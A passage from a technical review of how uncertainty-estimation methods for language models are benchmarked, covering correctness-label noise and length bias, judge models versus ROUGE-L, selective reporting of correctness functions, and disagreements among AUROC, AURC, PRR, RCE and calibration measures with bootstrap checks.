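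*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) simulates this kind of noise by taking scores with true AUROCs between 0.5 and 1 and flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. The results match the paper's formula for balanced data, in which e errors among N answers shift the AUROC by (e/N) × |2A − 1|. This is the formula above with a = b = e/N. Good methods therefore lose the most. With 10% noise, a perfect ranking has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while a random one stays at 0.5.

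Random mistakes do not change the expected order of the methods, because every margin shrinks by the same factor. (The order would reverse if a + b were above 1, but such labels would be worse than guessing.) The gaps between methods also shrink, from 0.05 to 0.039 in the first row of the table and to 0.008 in the second. Sampling error does not shrink with them, so the wrong method is more likely to come first by chance.

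Faulty labels have a different effect on measures that use the confidence values themselves. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, answers with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% appear to be right only 86% of the time. A method whose accepted answers have a true error rate of 1% appears to have an error rate of 10.8%, so it would fail a 5% limit that it easily meets.

### Mistakes that follow the uncertainty score

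Amit and colleagues also calculated that, in a balanced dataset, mislabeling 10% of the answers can move an AUROC by up to about 0.2 if the errors fall on the most damaging answers. Random errors at the same rate would move an AUROC of 0.8 by only 0.06.

Labelling mistakes can correlate with an uncertainty score when both depend on a common factor, such as answer length. Suppose 600 answers are right and 400 wrong, and half of each group are long. Length then carries no information about correctness, and an uncertainty score that only separates long answers from short ones has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function labels half of the 300 long right answers as wrong because they contain many words that are missing from the reference. Of the 550 answers now labelled wrong, 350 are long, compared with 150 of the 450 labelled right. The AUROC of the length-based score rises to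 0.65. A second method, with a true AUROC of 0.65 and scores unrelated to length, falls to 0.61 and now ranks below the length-based score.

Santilli and colleagues prove in general that a method's AUROC comes out too high if the correctness function tends to pass the answers in which the method is confident, whether or not they are right, and too low if it tends to fail them. Length is one possible influence on both confidence and the correctness label. They suggest that rare words could be another, since unfamiliar wording can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

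### Answer length in seven correctness functions

To test whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and uncertainties fixed and changed only the correctness function. They used four question sets, eight uncertainty methods and four models from 2023 and 2024, each with about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). Three of the seven correctness functions measure word overlap: ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 score from the SQuAD benchmark. Two, BERTScore and SentenceBERT, compare numerical representations of the texts. The other two are AlignScore and Qwen2.5 72B acting as a judge.

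They also had people check 450 of Qwen2.5 7B's answers. Four raters decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table shows how well each function's labels agreed with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, and how the labels correlated with the number of tokens in the answer:

| Correctness function | Cut-off | Kappa with the raters | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
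| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 | −0.5 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Judging model | none | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The human raters agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the judging model did about as well as another person would have. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 and SentenceBERT with a threshold of 0.9 had a kappa of zero, partly because the prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, while most reference answers are much shorter than a sentence. As a result, ROUGE-L at 0.5 marks nearly every answer wrong.

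The uncertainty methods depend on length as well. These are the correlations of four confidence scores with length and with two kinds of label:

| Confidence score | Length | ROUGE-L label (F1, cut-off 0.3) | Judging model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity, sign reversed | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
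| Classifier trained on the judging model's labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With correctness labels from ROUGE-L, sequence likelihood looks like a good method and perplexity looks worse than chance. With labels from the judging model, perplexity does slightly better than sequence likelihood. The two classifiers use the same internal states of the model and differ only in their training labels. The one trained on ROUGE-L labels seems to have learned largely to recognise short answers.

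Averaged over models and datasets, answer length in tokens had a competitive AUROC when the correctness labels came from functions based on word overlap or text representations, but the lowest when they came from the judging model. AlignScore, the judging model and ROUGE-L recall agreed best with people, and the ranking of methods was more stable across these three functions. But a model could inflate its ROUGE-L recall by listing several candidate answers, because the function ignores extra words.

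Santilli and colleagues recommend using a model to grade the answers, but they warn that its grades need to be checked against human grades before it is used on a new task. They also warn that if the same model helps to produce the uncertainty scores, its mistakes may appear in both the grades and the scores.

### ROUGE-L against a judging model

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much AUROCs change when a judging model replaces ROUGE-L. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both from 2024, answered between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of three datasets. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and the other from GPT-4o-mini. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets:

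| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Entropy adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

The last three methods use the model's internal states. With ROUGE-L labels, eRank came first for Llama and EigenScore for Mistral. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first for both models, and eRank fell to fourth.

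The headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the original value gives a drop of 31%. The margin over chance fell by 76%, from 0.352 to 0.084, which is a better guide to how much of the apparent signal disappeared.

On the same questions, switching from the judge's labels to ROUGE-L's multiplied the margin of semantic entropy by 1.5, that of eRank by 2.4 and that of perplexity by 4.2. Random labeling mistakes would shrink every margin by the same factor, so the mistakes in at least one set of labels must be related to the scores.

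The human check suggests that ROUGE-L's labels are less accurate than the judge's. Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. These rates exaggerate the problem for the full dataset because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. The judge also mislabelled many answers in this sample.

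Length again seems to be the main link between the faulty labels and the uncertainty scores. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Mistral's answers above 100 tokens always scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, even when they were right. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. Four repetitions raised an AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

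Janiak and colleagues then used answer length itself as an uncertainty estimate, this time putting five example answers in the prompt and using the judge's correctness labels. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the standard deviation of the ten lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity.

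This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when a model judged correctness. But the tasks differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for a full sentence every time, while Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, so a long reply could indicate that the model had no short answer to give. Janiak and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, and a refusal is often longer than a two-word answer. Length can therefore be a real predictor in one test and a labelling artefact in another. Reporting its AUROC with a length-independent correctness function helps to distinguish the two cases.

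### Choosing the labels that favour a method

If rankings depend on the correctness function, a researcher can pick the function that favours a particular method. To test how far this could go, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 methods was among the best three on their question-answering tests, first with an average over several judging models, and then with whichever correctness function favoured that method most.

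| Method | Among the best three, average of judges | Among the best three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the top answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. Some gain is inevitable when picking the best of several results, but these gains are large enough to make a mediocre method look like the best. Readers can't tell whether this has happened in a paper that uses only one correctness function.

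On CoQA and SQuAD, the main disagreement was between rankings based on judging models and rankings based on word-overlap scores. This was partly due to the standard implementations of two overlap scores, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. ROUGE-2 returns zero if either text has fewer than two words, and BLEU returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so BLEU gives zero even to a perfect match.

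### When a different judge made little difference

Changing the judging model had less effect on the results in a study by Agnimo and colleagues. They first used Llama 3.1 70B to grade three models from 2023 on short factual questions, long answers about Wikipedia topics, and questions about things that do not exist. They then repeated the grading with a Qwen model and recalculated the results for the uncertainty methods.

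On the short questions and the nonexistent topics, the two judges mostly agreed and gave similar results. On the long answers, Qwen found fewer hallucinations, but the comparison of methods did not change. Agnimo and colleagues attribute this to the two judges ranking the answers similarly by quality. A more lenient judge that keeps the same ranking has much the same effect as a lower quality cut-off, and the cut-off mattered less here than the ranking.

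This result fits the earlier ones. Santilli and colleagues also found fairly stable rankings among the functions that agreed with human judgments, and large changes only when they used functions with a strong length bias. But agreement between two judges does not prove either is right. If both scored a certain style of answer too highly, the rankings would be stable but biased.

### Better labels

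The easiest improvement is to make the answers look like the references. Janiak and colleagues measured how much AUROC drops when the judge replaces ROUGE-L. Putting five examples in the prompt reduced this drop from 17% to 4% for eRank with Llama, but only from 22% to 20% for perplexity with Mistral.

A sample of answers graded by people makes it possible to estimate a and b, and then to undo the shrinkage:

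true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (1 − a − b).

In the example with a 40% base error rate, this correction turns 0.736 back into 0.80. It is valid only if the labelling mistakes are random, which can be checked on the same sample. If they are, then among the answers that people consider right, those the correctness function labelled wrong should have about the same uncertainties as the rest. If their uncertainties are higher, the function is inflating the method's AUROC.

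Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judging models with different prompts, calculating the AUROC separately for each judge, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the AUROC varied with the choice of judge and prompt by a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved that standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. The grading for all their experiments cost about $40.

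Averaging AUROCs across judges makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but the average is still biased towards 0.5. If three judges each mislabel 10% of a balanced dataset at random, a perfect ranking gets an average AUROC of 0.90. If the judges' mistakes were independent, labels chosen by majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the AUROC would be 0.97. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so voting would help less.

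Neither approach can repair a wrong reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues found obvious labelling problems in most of the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most. One question asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of, and the stored answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful way to find questions to remove. The human check by Santilli and colleagues would have missed such cases because the raters were told to rely on the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

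### Labels that need no judge

A program can check the answers to some tasks. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. When they tested judging models on COLLIE, most failed to reproduce the ranking of methods that the exact labels gave, and only the largest, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close. A text can meet every constraint and have nothing in common with the example answer, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the text is correct.

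Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT to get exact labels for long answers. A program generates tasks that each have one correct output, such as multiplying matrices or translating DNA, and compares the model's output with the correct one piece by piece. They tested more than 50 models on SALT, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Exact labels still depend on a decision about what counts as right. Suppose the correct list is 4, 7, 9, 2 and a model writes 7, 9, 2. All three numbers are wrong if the lists are compared by position, but right if the lists are aligned first. Amit and colleagues compare by position, because a correct value in the wrong cell of a matrix is still a mistake. Results on such tasks may not carry over to other tasks. The ranking of confidence scores on SALT agreed much better with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, than with the ranking on MMLU-Pro,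 a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

A third option is to replace correctness with another sign of risk. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested whether uncertainty is higher for questions that have no answer, and whether it rises as they shuffle more of the words in a passage the model reads. The researcher creates these conditions, so nobody has to grade answers to get the labels. But the labels don't show whether a particular answer is right. Adjusting scores for length helped in the shuffling test and hurt in practically all the others, so a method chosen by its response to shuffled text could be poor at catching wrong answers.

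## How often does the choice of measure change which method wins?

Measures that depend only on how a method ranks the answers usually put the methods in a similar order, often with the same winner. Results differ more often when one of the measures tests a fixed threshold or treats the confidences as probabilities. Changing the questions reorders the methods more than changing the measure does.

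### AURC and AUGRC on images

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six. To check that this did not depend on a few test images, they took 500 bootstrap samples, each as large as the test set and drawn from it at random with replacement. They ordered the methods by their average rank over the samples.

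The figure of five out of six overstates the effect of the measure alone, because Traub and colleagues chose the training settings of several methods separately for each measure. The same method name can therefore refer to two differently trained networks. In their appendix, they also rank the methods on the full test sets with the same settings for both measures, and the changes are smaller. In the next table, DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an extra option to abstain, and Monte Carlo dropout combines several runs of a network with random parts switched off. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks.

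| Dataset | First on both AURC and AUGRC | Same three leaders? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Monte Carlo dropout | yes | 1.00 |
| CAMELYON-17 | three DeepGamblers scores, tied | yes | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepGamblers with dropout | yes | 0.97 |
| SVHN | DeepGamblers with dropout | no | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | two DeepGamblers scores, tied | no | 0.87 |
| BREEDS | DeepGamblers with dropout | yes | 0.78 |

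The top three methods change on two datasets, but the winner does not change on any. The appendix covers 15 more tests on shifted data, such as corrupted photographs or classes missing from the training set. In all 21 tests, at least one method comes first on both measures.

Ranks can also make small differences look large. On BREEDS, which has the lowest correlation, three scores based on Monte Carlo dropout fall from fourth, fifth and sixth place on AURC to seventh, ninth and tenth on AUGRC. But the AUGRC values of the methods in fourth to ninth place differ by less than 2%.

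A more substantial reversal occurs on CIFAR-10, where AURC ranks the less accurate classifier higher (see the section on rejection curves). The DeepGamblers abstention score ranks eighth on AURC and third on AUGRC, while the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout ranks fifth on AURC and seventh on AUGRC. The DeepGamblers score has a 7% lower AUGRC than the dropout entropy, but four errors among its most confident 27% of predictions raise its AURC.

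### AUROC, PRR and RCE on language models

Agnimo and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for language models, with 46 uncertainty estimates, four tasks and three models from 2023. Their prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is the kind that counts only the answers kept, over the full range of rejection rates. These are the best methods for Llama 2 13B, leaving out the answer-length baseline:

| Task | Best AUROC | Best PRR | Best RCE |
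|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (answers based on a source text) | attention score, 0.69 | attention score, 0.39 | repeated self-check, 0.07 |
| PreciseWikiQA (short factual answers) | semantic density, 0.75 | semantic density, 0.46 | semantic density, 0.07 |
| LongWiki (long factual answers) | three methods tied, 0.68 | the same three, 0.38 | the same three, 0.05 |
| NonExistentRefusal (questions about invented things) | attention score, 0.87 | attention score, 0.75 | claim-conditioned probability, 0.08 |

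The attention score uses the model's attention weights. The repeated self-check asks the model ten times whether its answer is true and counts the replies. Semantic density compares the meanings of sampled answers, as do the three methods tied on LongWiki. Claim-conditioned probability is a likelihood that ignores alternative tokens that would not change the claim's meaning.

On each of the four tasks, the same method wins by AUROC and by PRR, but on two of them a different method wins by rank-calibration error (RCE). On the questions about invented things, the attention score has a slightly higher AUROC than claim-conditioned probability, but its RCE of 0.17 is about twice as high. This can happen because RCE doesn't measure how far quality falls as uncertainty rises.

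Over all 12 combinations of task and model, the Spearman correlation between the AUROC and PRR rankings was between 0.91 and 0.98. AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve agreed about as well (0.86 to 0.99). RCE agreed less well with AUROC (0.72 to 0.96) and with PRR (0.60 to 0.94).

Methods that do badly on every measure account for much of these correlations, and the ranking of the leading methods can still change with the measure. The lowest correlation, 0.60, is for Llama 2 7B on the short factual questions. In that setting, nine of the leading methods have AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.75. Among these nine, the correlation between the PRR and RCE rankings is about −0.6, so methods with better PRR tend to have worse RCE. For example, a score that adds up token probabilities weighted by relevance has the lowest PRR of the nine (0.30) and ties for the best RCE (0.11).

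I would not read much into that order, though, because only 130 of the 1,767 answers were right and the RCE values have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05.

Amit and colleagues found even closer agreement in their study of long-form answers. AUROC and PRR had an almost perfect rank correlation on their SALT tasks, which have exact right-or-wrong labels, when they pooled the parts of all answers, so they concentrated on AUROC. They also cite two other studies, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 on question sets such as TriviaQA and GSM8K.

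The almost perfect correlation between AUROC and PRR would be trivial if Amit and colleagues used the all-answers PRR, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1 for these labels. They cite Malinin and Gales for PRR, but the citation doesn't show which version they used. The correlation was high but no longer almost perfect when they calculated both measures within each answer, which suggests they used the kept-answers version. With the all-answers version, the formula would still hold, so the correlation should not have dropped. Numerical approximations in short answers could also explain the drop.

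The formula is not needed to explain why the two measures agree, because Agnimo and colleagues used the kept-answers version and still found correlations above 0.9.

The study of language models that mark students' work, described in the section on graded quality, fits the same pattern. Its AUROC and C-index rankings differ by a single swap, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

### Changing the task or the model

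Agnimo and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, calculated over pairs of methods, to measure how well a ranking by AUROC carries over to another task or model. The next table converts all the correlations into the share of pairs whose order reverses. For the Spearman correlations, the conversion is an approximation that assumes the two sets of values are jointly normal.

| What changes | Correlation of the rankings | Pairs of methods that reverse |
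|---|---|---|
| AUROC to PRR | Spearman, 0.91 to 0.98 | 6–13% |
| AUROC to RCE | Spearman, 0.72 to 0.96 | 9–24% |
| Model, on the same task | Kendall, 0.30 to 0.71 | 15–35% |
| Task, with the same model | Kendall, 0.09 to 0.13 | 44–46% |

If the order on the second task were random, 50% of the pairs would reverse. We therefore can't predict much better than chance which methods will do well on one task from how they did on another. With Mistral 7B, for instance, a score based on whether sampled answers imply one another had the best AUROC on the short factual questions (0.81) and one of the worst on RAGTruth (0.29).

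The methods ranked fairly similarly across models on the long and short factual questions (tau of 0.71 and 0.66), but less so on RAGTruth (0.34) and the questions about invented things (0.30). On RAGTruth, sequence likelihood was among the best methods for Mistral 7B, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its AUROC was only 0.53 for Llama 2 7B.

The tasks differ in their questions and in what counts as an error, which is an unsupported passage in one task, a wrong fact in another and a failure to reject a false premise in a third. Changing the task therefore also changes the correctness function. The low tau combines the effects of different questions and different correctness functions, and the study cannot separate them.

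The bottom of the ranking was more stable than the top. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an answer's internal representation is compared with a set of training examples, was among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because it comes from the same model as the other answers.

### When one measure fixes the threshold

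Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared 12 methods on 12 models that answer questions about images. The models come from the InternVL and QwenVL families and have between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The study used three measures:

- AUROC
- the largest coverage that keeps selective risk at or below 20%
- detection accuracy, the share of answers that a program handles correctly at one fixed threshold, by flagging a wrong answer or leaving a right one alone

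To measure detection accuracy, the researchers pooled up to 60 answers from each benchmark and used them to choose one threshold for each model and method. They then applied that threshold to every benchmark.

Kernel language entropy had the best average score across all the benchmarks on all three measures. It resembles semantic entropy but uses degrees of similarity between sampled answers instead of fixed groups. When methods are ranked by their average scores, the rank correlation is 0.95 between AUROC and coverage, 0.87 between AUROC and detection accuracy, and 0.80 between coverage and detection accuracy.

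The agreement breaks down for particular lengths of answer. The next table shows four of the methods, with detection accuracy in percent:

| Method | AUROC, one sentence | Coverage | Detection accuracy | AUROC, long answers | Coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 71.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 68.0 |
| Replying "UNKNOWN" | 0.67 | 0.34 | 76.0 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 61.9 |
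| Kernel language entropy | 0.68 | 0.56 | 63.7 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 68.8 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.40 | 63.1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 68.9 |

On long answers, each measure has a different winner, but the gaps are small and the two test sets have only 60 and 218 questions. The reversal is larger on one-sentence answers, where kernel language entropy is second on both AUROC and coverage but has a detection accuracy of 63.7%. A program that flagged nothing would score 68.7%, the share of answers that are right, and nine of the 12 methods score lower than that.

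The shared threshold is the likely reason for the reversal. Sampled sentences vary more in wording than sampled multiple-choice answers, which raises their uncertainty scores. A threshold that suits a mixture of formats can therefore flag too many correct sentences. Choosing a separate threshold for one-sentence answers might remove much of the reversal without changing the scores.

Replying "UNKNOWN" has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The reply means the same at any answer length, so the threshold carries over easily, and the method has the best detection accuracy on one-sentence answers. But it allows only two levels of coverage, either all the answers or only those without an "UNKNOWN". If more than 20% of the answers without an "UNKNOWN" are wrong, no threshold meets the limit and the coverage is zero.

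### When one measure tests calibration

Amit and colleagues compared simple ways of turning token probabilities into a confidence for each part of an answer. The sum of the log-probabilities gave the best AUROC, while the highest single token probability narrowly gave the best expected calibration error (ECE). Scores based on token probabilities beat confidences stated by the model on both measures.

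Part of the disagreement comes from how scores are converted into probabilities. The researchers tried several mappings, and the one that replaced each score with the accuracy of its bin gave the lowest ECE but lowered the AUROC. This mapping ties all scores in the same bin, and it can reverse the order of two bins if the less confident one is more accurate.

Whether reasoning appears to improve a model's uncertainty estimates also depends on the measure. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of otherwise identical models with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning improved the share of correct parts by 78% and ECE by 61%, in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23%. Further analysis suggested that the improvement in ECE came entirely from the higher accuracy.

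The fall in AUROC also needs careful interpretation, because the two models in each pair make different errors, as models A and B do in the section on AUROC in practice.

### Testing whether a reversal is real

Suppose method A has the better AUROC and method B the better AURC. A paired bootstrap can test whether both leads are larger than chance would produce:

1. Draw a sample of answers with replacement, keeping each answer's label together with its scores from both methods.
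2. Calculate A's lead on AUROC and B's lead on AURC in that sample.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the values for each lead.

The reversal has good support if both intervals lie entirely above zero. If only one does, the data show which method is better on that measure but not on the other.

Scoring both methods on the same sample makes a difference between them easier to detect, because they tend to do well or badly on the same draws. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.02, a gap of 0.03 is 1.1 standard errors of the difference when their errors are independent, and 2.4 when their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

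Agnimo and colleagues used paired intervals to compare methods with answer length on AUROC, but not to test reversals between measures. Their published standard deviations allow a rough check of one reversal. On the questions about invented things, the attention score led claim-conditioned probability by 0.02 on AUROC, which is 1.4 standard errors ignoring the pairing. The attention score's RCE was worse by 0.09, or 2.1 standard errors. The evidence is therefore stronger for the RCE difference than for the AUROC difference, but confirming either would require a paired test.

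The bootstrap also shows when a reversal depends on very few answers. In the ten-answer example from the first section, method Q has the better AURC because P's most confident answer is wrong. That answer is missing from 35% of bootstrap samples, and in those samples P's ranking is perfect, so Q cannot beat it. Q's lead on AURC is therefore weak evidence that Q would do better on new answers. In a large test, a single error is missing from about 37% of the samples, but four particular errors are all missing from only 2%.

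Traub and colleagues instead used their bootstrap samples to compare pairs of methods on each measure separately. They applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the 500 results for each pair, with a correction for multiple testing. They took the many significant differences as a sign that both rankings were stable.

The Wilcoxon test is too lenient here because all 500 bootstrap samples come from the same test images. If one method's lead is only a fifth of its standard error, that method would be ahead in about 58% of the samples. This is weak evidence that it would lead on new images, yet with 500 samples the lead would be highly significant under the test. Drawing more samples would increase the significance without adding any data. The interval in step 4 does not have this problem.

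How the researchers found the reversal also matters. With 45 methods there are 990 pairs, so some will reverse by chance, and a test of the most striking pair should correct for the search through the others. If several questions come from the same document, their errors may be related, so the bootstrap should draw whole documents instead of single answers. Agnimo and colleagues could not do this on RAGTruth because their data did not identify the source documents.

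### Finding the cause

Most of the reversals above have one of four causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | AURC and AUGRC on CIFAR-10 | Inspect the most confident errors, correct any wrong labels and recalculate |
| Calibration | ECE and AUROC on SALT | Fit the same type of mapping for every method and calculate AUROC before and after |
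| Choice of threshold | Detection accuracy and AUROC on one-sentence answers | Choose a threshold for each kind of question on separate answers |
| Sampling error | PRR and RCE among the leading methods for Llama 2 7B | Run a paired bootstrap on both measures |

More test answers will resolve a reversal caused by sampling error. A better mapping or threshold may resolve one caused by calibration or the choice of threshold. But genuine confident errors can make AURC and AUGRC keep disagreeing however large the test set is.
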